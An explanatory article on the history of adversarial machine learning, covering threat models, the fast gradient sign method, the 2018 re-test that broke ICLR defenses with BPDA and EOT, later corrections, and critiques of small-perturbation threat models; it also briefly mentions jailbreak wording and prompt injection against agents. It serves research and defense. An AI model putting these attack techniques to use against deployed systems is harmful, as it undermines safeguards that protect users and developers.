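# How computer security and machine learning researchers have worked together, and disagreed, on AI safety

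## What each field means by a secure system

Computer security is the study of how systems behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. Machine learning is the practice of building programs that learn a task from examples rather than from hand-written rules. The two fields have overlapped since the early 2000s, when spammers began to write emails to evade filters that had learned to recognise spam. Many security researchers have worked on machine learning since about 2017. They brought ways of describing an attacker, attacks designed against particular defenses, and customs about when to publish a flaw. They also brought a stricter standard for whether a defense works, which causes much of the friction between the fields.

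The work matters to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because several of its problems involve an attacker. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, and some users look for wording that gets past this training. A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model without the developer's controls. An agent, a model that reads mail, browses the web or runs programs for a user, may come across text that a stranger planted to redirect it (prompt injection). Good average behavior on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a system is secure against any of these attacks.

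### Two ways of judging a filter

Suppose a filter meant to block malicious email attachments classifies 99 of 100 test files correctly. A machine learning researcher would consider this a good result, because the filter will make about ten mistakes on the next thousand files if they come from the same source as the test files. A security researcher would focus on the file the filter got wrong, because an attacker who finds it will send only that file, and the filter will fail every time.

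Behind the disagreement is machine learning researchers' traditional assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote to a security workshop, Goodfellow (2018) pointed out that an attacker violates both parts of this assumption. The attacker sends unusual inputs, which changes the distribution, and can send the same successful input repeatedly, so the draws are no longer independent. Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, though someone searching for one deliberately may do much better.

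The machine learning habit is reasonable where nobody is attacking. Most inputs to most classifiers have not been tampered with, and hardening a classifier usually reduces its accuracy on those inputs somewhat. Goodfellow compared an undefended image classifier with a hardened one and found the hardened one worth choosing only if adversarial inputs made up at least about 7.1% of the total. That figure was uncertain because a better attack could lower the accuracy of either model.

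### What a claim of security has to state

No system withstands every conceivable attacker, so security researchers start from a threat model, a description of an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Someone attacking a malware filter wants a malicious file to pass as harmless, and may alter the file in any way that leaves it working. Research on images usually allows the attacker to change each pixel by at most a small amount, written ε. Carlini and colleagues count the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also determines what counts as breaking the defense. If researchers claim that a defense withstands changes up to a certain size, someone who defeats it with a larger change has learned something useful about its limits but has not, on this view, broken it.

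A security claim must also state what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and gradients (the directions of change that raise or lower some quantity fastest), while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Security researchers prefer to assume that the attacker knows the design. They call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle, after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, and under it a cipher should stay safe even when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a machine learning defense a similar secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by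 subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

In a static evaluation, researchers test a defense against a fixed set of attacks that existed before it did. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works. Goodfellow describes the difference as a matter of who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. The problem becomes extremely difficult when the defender moves first, as anyone who releases a product must. Carlini and colleagues grant that a defense should pass the static test but think passing it shows very little, because the old attacks were tuned to old defenses and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. For example, obfuscated gradients make gradients useless to an attack algorithm without removing the vulnerable inputs. In a related complaint, the security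 researcher David Evans (2018) told the same workshop in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* that researchers should design a defense around an adversary's goals and capabilities, and that building one to stop particular attacks was a mistake.

An asymmetry follows. One working attack refutes a claim of security, and no number of failed attacks can prove it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, since the defender has to show that no attack exists. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. Strictly, the defender would like to know the model's loss (a number for how wrong its answer is) at the worst permitted version x′ of each input x, averaged over inputs:

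average over x of [ the maximum of loss(x′) over all x′ within ε of x ]

A few hundred samples are enough to estimate an ordinary average, but the maximum inside the brackets usually takes too much computation to find exactly, so researchers substitute the best attack they have. The original test can't rule out that a better attack will later lower the robust accuracy.

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a system is secure. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot observe that under reasonable assumptions a cryptographer can reliably send a message that an attacker cannot decrypt. They could not offer the same assurance for machine learning, because finding a bad input means solving an optimization problem that nobody had good theoretical tools to describe. They left open whether defense was hopeless in principle.

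Security researchers also have a custom called coordinated disclosure for announcing a successful attack. Whoever finds a flaw tells the system's owner first and publishes after an agreed time, often 90 days. The delay gives the owner a chance to fix the flaw before others exploit it, and the deadline discourages the owner from ignoring it.

### How an adversarial example is made

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. A training algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker uses the same calculus to adjust an image's pixels and raise the loss, leaving the weights unchanged. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes making some pixels very slightly darker and others very slightly lighter, which people do not notice.

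A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows why such small changes work. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. One picture of a cat scores +0.5.

The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, one hundredth of the range from black to white. They darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one (assuming no pixel is already fully black or white). Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0. The score falls from +0.5 to −0.5, so the classifier outputs "dog".

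Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If the attacker chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a fiftieth of what the attacker needs. This is why a system can pass many random tests and still fail against the first deliberate attack. The effect of a deliberate attack also depends on the number of pixels. With 100 pixels and the same weights, it would move the total by only 0.01.

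In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated how far small changes to a linear model's inputs can shift its output. If the model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker can change each input by up to ε, the attacker can shift the weighted sum by up to ε × m × n. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the limit on each change stays the same. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction left the digits legible to a person but raised the error rate to 99%.

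For deep networks, which are not linear, they proposed acting as if the network were linear close to the input. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input x, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. In their best-known demonstration, a step about the size of the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image can store changed a network's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". Another network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on altered images as well lowered its error rate on them to 17.9%. However, Goodfellow and Papernot later reported that models hardened against fast one-step attacks usually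 still fail against slower attacks that take many steps.

It is doubtful that near-linearity is the real cause in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in its measurements, an image and its altered version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bent significantly more along the attack direction than along a random one. The method works regardless, and theoretical work on the subject continues, recently in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

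### From spam filters to deep networks, 2004 to 2013

Twenty years ago, spammers were exploiting a sum similar to the one in the cat example. Naive Bayes, a common spam filter, gave each word a weight according to how much more often it occurred in spam than in legitimate mail, then added up the weights. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest between filter and spammer as a game in which each has costs and payoffs. The test set contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. At one setting of the costs, the filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when a spammer who knew the filter could add as many as 20 well-chosen words to each message.

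Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that allowed for this spammer. It missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail, but this result depended on the spammer assuming that the filter made no allowance for attacks. In a longer version of the game, the spammer could learn from the new filter's decisions but still treated it as an ordinary naive Bayes filter. This falls short of an adaptive attack by the later standard. They listed a spammer who plans against the improved filter among the next steps for research.

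In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek soon objected that it was unrealistic to assume a spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their spammer starts without that knowledge, and they gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it. This result gives some support to Kerckhoffs's principle, because keeping such a filter secret may not keep it safe for long.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) widened the question from spam to learning systems in general. Their main example was a program that watches a network for intruders. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the trained system, whether the attacker seeks one particular error or any error, and whether the aim is to get malicious input past the system or to cause so many errors that the operators switch it off. They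 assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm, "as a standard security practice".

A small community formed around these questions. The machine learning conference NIPS held a workshop on them in 2007, and a regular Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) followed. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Huang, Joseph and colleagues developed from a 2010 AISec talk, still described the field as "emerging".

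In 2013 two groups independently found that attacks using gradients could defeat neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how the security group found this. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Battista Biggio and his collaborators suspected that the attack had failed because it was suited to linear classifiers. They wrote one that followed the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, and it evaded several kinds, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov then used the new attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. This is an early, clear example of a defense that looked strong until someone designed an attack for it.

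The other group had no attacker in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, its members wanted to see what deep networks base their answers on, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They expected the change to be visible in the object or its background. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported instead that a "hardly perceptible" change was enough, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. The second finding was more worrying for security because it lets an attacker without access to a model practise on a substitute. Goodfellow, who worked on that paper and coined the term "adversarial example" for it, calls the two discoveries concurrent and acknowledges that Biggio's group published first.

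Because the two fields started from different points, they disagreed about what to measure. The smallest change that fools a network is a good measure of its sensitivity. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change and will use all the change permitted to make the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal, and by 2018 Goodfellow too preferred a definition that did not mention the size of the change.

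By then the audience had grown much larger, and Evans projected more than 1,200 papers on adversarial examples for 2018 alone. He and Goodfellow both spoke that year at the first Deep Learning and Security Workshop, held alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences. AISec had reached its tenth edition the year before. Since 2023 the two fields have also shared a full conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML).

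## The 2018 re-testing of nine published defenses against adversarial examples

Many papers on adversarial examples proposed defenses, and usually the only evidence that these worked came from their inventors' own tests. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began checking such tests in 2016. They started with defensive distillation, which trains a classifier in two rounds so that its output barely reacts to small changes in the input. Existing attacks failed on it because the gradients they followed were almost zero. Carlini and Wagner succeeded with an attack that used the network's raw scores instead of the probabilities computed from them. In 2017 they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, mostly with attacks designed to evade the specific detector.

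They then joined Anish Athalye of MIT to re-test defenses that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, had just accepted for 2018. The three posted their results on 1 February, within days of the acceptance decisions and before the conference met. The final paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), covered nine defenses whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine seemed strong because they made gradients useless to an attacker. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

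The attackers kept to the threat model that each defense's inventors had chosen, including the limit on how far the image could change. (Whether real attackers would respect such limits is a separate dispute.)

Early versions of the paper report that seven of eight defenses relied on useless gradients. Athalye and colleagues added the ninth defense, cascade adversarial training, after the 15 February version. It did not rely on useless gradients, so the count stayed at seven. In the first abstract, they also claimed to examine "all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018", which was too broad. In a later talk, they counted 13 defense papers at the conference, of which nine were in scope.

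### Three ways to hide a gradient, and three ways around them

The strongest attacks of the time took many small gradient steps, while the fast gradient sign method takes one. In projected gradient descent, if a step takes the image outside the permitted range, the attacker moves it back to the edge. The re-tests used between 100 and 10,000 steps of such methods, which all need a gradient that points in a direction that helps fool the model.

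Researchers already knew that a defense could lack useful gradients and still be vulnerable, and they called this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defense makes masking unavoidable. Several inventors of these defenses were trying to clean up the image or make the network less linear, and the loss of gradients was a side effect.

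**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes an operation without a useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose an image has a single pixel with a brightness of 0.32. The defense rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth, which gives 0.3. The classifier then computes a score of 0.38 minus the rounded brightness, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here the score is +0.08, so it outputs "cat".

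An attacker may change the brightness by up to 0.05. They try 0.321 to see which direction lowers the score, but this rounds to 0.3, as the original value does, and the score does not change. Because the slope is exactly zero, a gradient attack stops at its first step.

The technique that Athalye and colleagues devised for this problem is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A network's forward pass computes the answer, and its backward pass computes the gradient. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth one on the backward pass. If the defense is a filter g placed in front of a classifier f, and g returns roughly the image it received, the attacker can pretend for the purpose of the gradient that g does nothing:

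∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In the rounding example, the attacker rounds 0.32 to 0.3, finds that the slope of the score at 0.3 is −1, and uses that as the slope for the original pixel. The negative slope tells them to brighten the pixel. A step of 0.02 takes it to 0.34, which still rounds to 0.3. A second step takes it to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4. The score is now −0.02 and the classifier outputs "dog". The total change is 0.04, within the limit. Although the rounding hid the direction of the attack, in this case it also made the attack slightly easier, because without rounding a brightness of 0.36 would have scored +0.02 and still counted as "cat".

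When a layer changes its input a great deal, the attacker can approximate it with any smooth function that behaves similarly, instead of the identity. The approximation makes each step less accurate, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the substitute only on the backward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass too, the attack was many times weaker against one defense and failed against another.

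**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that use randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. An attacker who computes a gradient for one random choice may find a change that works only for that choice. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had developed with other colleagues in 2017. The attacker looks for a change that works on average over the defense's random transformations t, drawn from a distribution T. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients:

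∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))], with t drawn from T

The attacker can therefore sample several transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each, and follow the average gradient. They need to know the distribution of transformations but not the random numbers the defense will draw.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long loop before it classifies anything. The gradient has to pass back through every round of the loop, and can become too small or too large to be of much use. Over 200 rounds, multiplying it by 0.9 each time would leave less than a billionth of it, while multiplying it by 1.1 would make it almost 200 million times larger.

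Here the attacker can change the variable they search over, which is called reparameterization. Suppose the loop g turns any input into a "clean" image. The attacker finds a smooth function h that only produces images g would leave alone:

x = h(z), where g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

They then search over z instead of pixels. The loop does not alter the images h(z), so they can compute the gradient of f(h(z)) without differentiating through the loop.

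### The nine results

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in the table below, are standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in many more. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits and the easiest of the three. A limit of 0.031 per pixel is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The "overall" limits apply to the distance between whole images, scaled by the number of pixels.

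| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Images | Permitted change | Robust accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 5% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 overall | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% (corrected in 2020 to 0.1%) |
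| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 overall | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | none | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | 15% |

Because the collections differ so much in difficulty, a figure for one defense is not always comparable with a figure for another.

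Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, in which the ones rise with brightness like mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors, including Goodfellow, wanted to break the near-linear behavior that he and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples in 2014. *Thermometer Encoding* reported CIFAR-10 accuracy of 50% for the encoding alone and about 79% for a network also trained on adversarial examples, both under the strongest white-box attack its authors knew of. BPDA replaced the encoding's hard steps with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, which lowered accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combined defense.

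The input transformations included JPEG compression, cropping, and "quilting", which rebuilds an image from small patches of clean ones. Their inventors had measured over 60% accuracy for the strongest versions. Quilting is random and cannot be differentiated, so the attackers combined EOT and BPDA. They made the classifier assign a wrong label of their choice to every image they tried.

The paper that introduced random resizing and padding reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizings, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". The re-test used expectation over transformation (EOT), which samples a few resizings at a time instead of working through all of them. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

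PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are both designed to move an altered image back towards normal images before classifying it. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). Given an input x, it searches for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, and passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x. The generator has learned only from ordinary digits, so it should be unable to reproduce the attacker's noise. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) also expected the search loop to make white-box gradient attacks difficult.

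Reparameterization seems well suited to this defense because the attacker can search over z directly for images that the generator can already produce. Athalye and colleagues succeeded every time against an idealised Defense-GAN whose search always found the nearest image, and the average change was only about 1.4 times that needed to fool an undefended classifier. The real search is less exact and often shifted the attacker's image slightly, which was enough to undo the attack. They then used BPDA instead, which worked on 45% of images and left the 55% accuracy shown in the table. BPDA also lowered PixelDefend's accuracy from the 46% its inventors claimed to 9%, so reparameterization did not defeat any of the nine defenses in the 2018 paper as their inventors had built them.

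### Adversarial training, which stood

Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained their network on adversarial examples from the slower, many-step kind of attack that usually defeated models hardened against one-step attacks. For each image, they ran projected gradient descent to find a damaging change δ within the limit ε, then adjusted the weights θ to get the altered image right:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of loss(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ within ε ]

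The maximum inside the brackets is what makes robustness hard to measure, so the training works only as well as the attack used to approximate that maximum. For example, the thermometer network had also trained on adversarial examples, but they came from its inventors' attack on the encoding, which was much weaker than BPDA. Its accuracy under attack was 30%, lower than that of Madry's network, which had no thermometer encoding.

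Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that Madry's group had claimed for its defense. They noted that the group's evaluation had checked for every sign of obfuscated gradients that they themselves had listed. In their conference talk, they named this defense as a challenge for others because they "were not able to break it at all".

This was a limited success. An accuracy of 47% means the attack still fooled the network on more than half of the test images. Other researchers had found the method difficult to apply at the scale of ImageNet, and training against small changes to every pixel gave limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Cascade adversarial training, the other defense that held up, had a reported accuracy of only 16% at a limit where Madry's network scored above 70%. Its developers had tested it against a strong attack from the beginning, so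 there was little for the re-test to correct.

### Five warning signs

Researchers can check for masked gradients before anyone designs a special attack. Athalye and colleagues described five results that should make researchers suspect them. The early version included only the first four below.

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. The longer attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably got stuck.
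- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker does and more. The thermometer authors had evidence of this in their own results. Images made to fool a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. Someone who may change an image completely can turn a cat into a dog. In the Defense-GAN authors' own white-box test, an attack with no such limit fooled even the weakest model only 30% of the time.
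- Random guessing, with 100,000 or more tries near the original image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing much larger changes does not make the attack much more successful.

These checks compare attacks with each other, so they can reveal a bad test even when nobody knows the true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case of masked gradients, so a defense could pass every check and still have them.

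### The defense authors' objections

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the teams behind the defenses and reproduced the original claims against the original, weaker attacks. In the paper's acknowledgements, they thanked members of five of the seven affected teams for discussing their defenses. They did not list anyone from the teams behind stochastic activation pruning or Defense-GAN, and later work had to correct the paper's result on the first defense and complete its result on the second.

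Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's internal units, and is more likely to keep those with large values. It scales up the rest to keep the total signal about the same. Its inventors had tested it only against one-step attacks. The 2018 re-test averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step of the attack and reported that the network's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

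In 2020 Guneet Dhillon, the first author of the defense, and Carlini published *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, which explains that the re-test had attacked a weakened copy. The original defense runs each image through the network many times and averages the outputs. Carlini, who wrote the copy and took sole responsibility for the mistake, had left this step out. To match the accuracy that the inventors reported on ordinary images, he had to draw twice as many units per layer as they recommended, which removed much of the randomness.

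Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then looked for the warning signs and found one. Images made only to fool the undefended network succeeded against the defended one 70% of the time. This suggested that the undefended network's gradients were more useful for the attack. They kept the random switching on the forward pass but removed it from the backward pass, which lowered the defended network's accuracy to 0.1%.

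The attackers were right that the defense did not work, but its inventors were right about the experiment, and the published evidence against the defense was faulty for two years. Dhillon and Carlini say they found the error only because both teams had released their code. They add that the need for a different setting should have been a clue at the time. An attacker who rebuilds another team's defense can make the same kind of mistake as a defender who runs a weak attack, and the attacker's mistake may be harder to notice because everybody expects the defense to fail.

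Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy could have meant that the defense offered real protection or that nobody had found the right attack. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) settled this in a July 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They returned to the idea of searching over the generator's input z. This had been difficult because the defense's own search lands near the attacker's z but not exactly on it. They therefore looked for an image that the classifier would still get wrong after small random disturbances, averaging over 100 of them at each step. This combines reparameterization with EOT. Accuracy fell from 55% to 3%, with the same limit on the change to the image.

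Jalal and colleagues also found that the 2018 re-test had not used the original paper's settings. Samangouei and colleagues ran 200 search steps from each of 10 random starting points, while Athalye and colleagues ran 20,000 steps from each of 20. A longer search can weaken the defense by reproducing the attacker's noise along with the digit, as Samangouei and colleagues had warned. The shorter search is also less predictable, which makes it harder to attack. Jalal and colleagues allowed for this by trying several levels of disturbance, and they lowered the accuracy under the original settings to 5%. Samangouei and colleagues therefore had grounds to complain about the 55% figure, but their defense also failed under their own settings.

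The same team used its attack to improve adversarial training. It searched for pairs of similar generated images that the classifier labelled differently, and added these pairs to the training. For handwritten digits, accuracy under one standard attack rose to 96.26%, from a previous best of 91.88%.

Some of the other objections were about what the inventors had claimed. The team behind local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's neighbors are spread around it, told the attackers that it had never meant the measure as a defense. The team had used it to study how adversarial examples differ from normal images. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged this in the paper but kept the entry, because the team had also tried to evade its own detector, failed, and presented this as a sign of robustness. The attack did not need any of the three new techniques. It ignored the detector and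 produced images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The result refutes the claim about detection, but the objection is fair as far as the headline count goes. The attackers defeated five proposed defenses completely, along with one detector that its inventors did not propose as a defense.

"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" suggested that quilting might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it worked. This may be true, but it assumes a different threat model from the white-box one, and the re-test neither confirmed nor refuted it.

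Four of the teams had also proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the methods alone. When asked about this, Athalye and colleagues conceded that they had usually not tested the combination and had attacked the parts of some defenses separately. They argued that several weak defenses together are rarely much stronger than the best of them. Their results for two combinations support this, since thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse and PixelDefend added nothing to it. For random resizing and the input transformations, they relied on this general argument and did not measure the combination.

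### New rules for testing a defense

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, so the machine learning community evidently did not see it as an attack from outside. About half of the paper is advice on testing. In a second talk at that conference, Athalye and colleagues said that the usual line of code for computing test-set accuracy was no longer enough, and that the purpose of an evaluation is to try, and fail, to show that the defense is wrong.

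Much of the advice follows from this. A claim should be specific enough for others to refute, such as 90% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel by an attacker with full white-box access. A defense's inventors should assume the attacker has read their paper. They should not limit the attacker to a small number of steps, since a defense that merely makes each attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. They should release their code and trained model. Only four of the nine teams had released complete code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper.

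Athalye and colleagues also recommended finding the best attack for each image before taking the average. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first half of the test images, and a second attack fools it on the other half. Reporting the lower of the two accuracies gives 50%, but an attacker with both methods can fool the classifier on every image, so the robust accuracy is 0%.

Carlini, Athalye and seven others, including Madry and Goodfellow, expanded this advice in 2019 into *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which also sets out what a threat model must contain. The group included people who had built defenses and people who had broken them. By then it was becoming normal for inventors to try adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but the attempts were often weak. In 2020 Carlini, Madry and two other researchers re-tested thirteen newer defenses, most of which had already faced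 adaptive attacks from their inventors, and got around all of them. They contacted the inventors beforehand. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Designing a new attack for every defense takes skill and time, and the attack's quality depends on who designs it. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein partly addressed this problem in 2020 by releasing AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. One of the four does not use gradients, which helps expose defenses that mask them. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

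Croce, Hein and others also set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its standard rules exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that use randomness when they classify an image, and models that run an optimization loop first. These exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. A fixed set of attacks can't measure such defenses reliably, though some of them may work. Because AutoAttack is also fixed, a model can do well on it and still fail against a new attack, so the leaderboard also accepts lower figures from adaptive attacks.

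Most of the leading models on RobustBench use some form of adversarial training, with larger networks and far more training images than Madry's group had. By 2024, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 74%, compared with 47% for Madry's network at practically the same limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel. The two figures come from different attacks, so the size of the improvement is approximate. The 2024 model classified more than 90% of unaltered images correctly.

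## Whether small image perturbations were a security problem

The researchers who re-tested defenses in 2018 accepted the threat model that each defense's inventors had chosen. Other researchers were starting to object to the threat model itself. Most papers assumed that an attacker receives a random photograph and may change each pixel only slightly. The critics doubted that anyone who wanted to do harm would keep to those limits. If they were right, a defense could work as its inventors claimed without protecting anyone.

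Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) gave the most detailed early version of this complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found essentially the same rule in well over fifty papers. Four of the five researchers worked at Google Brain, a machine learning laboratory, so the complaint did not come only from security researchers. One of the four, Goodfellow, disagreed with his co-authors in places.

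### What a real attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues described attacks in terms of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, and who moves first. Their main addition to earlier threat models concerns the permitted actions. They asked whether the attacker must start from a given input, and what must stay the same when the attacker changes it.

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
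|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that nobody can detect | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, with any change that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks genuine to a person | a banned visitor passing a face recognition camera while guards watch |
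| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a certain payload | spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who stream a boxing match illegally have no reason to hide their changes to the video from viewers, who will accept a cropped picture as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer who sends an advertisement as an image can draw it from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

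The first row is closest to what most defense papers assumed, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product that fitted it. A less noticeable attack was often better for the attacker, who could deny it more easily or use it for longer. But attackers who could not make a change invisible could still use a visible one.

The usual limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it counts as a large change under every standard distance measure.

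### The stop sign and other scenarios

Defense papers sometimes mentioned a practical danger, most often a stop sign altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could do this. Gilmer and colleagues replied that someone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them down. The comparison slightly understates the danger of stickers, since other drivers will notice a fallen sign and may report it, while an altered one could stay up for longer. However, the stickers in the experiment were easy to see, so they did not fit the small-change rule either.

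The other scenarios had similar problems:

- **License plates.** A driver might alter a plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. But people can review the photographs, so a driver would do better with a spray or a cover that also defeats a human reader.
- **Checks.** A forger might make a cash machine read a larger amount than the one on the check. The bank will reverse the payment sooner if the image does not match the amount, which makes ordinary forgery more attractive.
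- **Face recognition.** Specially patterned glasses might fool the camera at a checkpoint. If there is also a guard, the attacker needs a disguise that fools both.
- **Malware.** The threat is real, but malware authors can rewrite their programs as much as they like, provided the programs still work.

Gilmer and colleagues also proposed the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training got 93.07% of unaltered images right, while one with adversarial training got 82.60%. At those rates, an attacker submitting random images would need about 14 tries on average to find an error in the first and about 6 in the second. The adversarially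 trained classifier did better on images with small deliberate changes, getting 51.59% right compared with 2.25% for the other.

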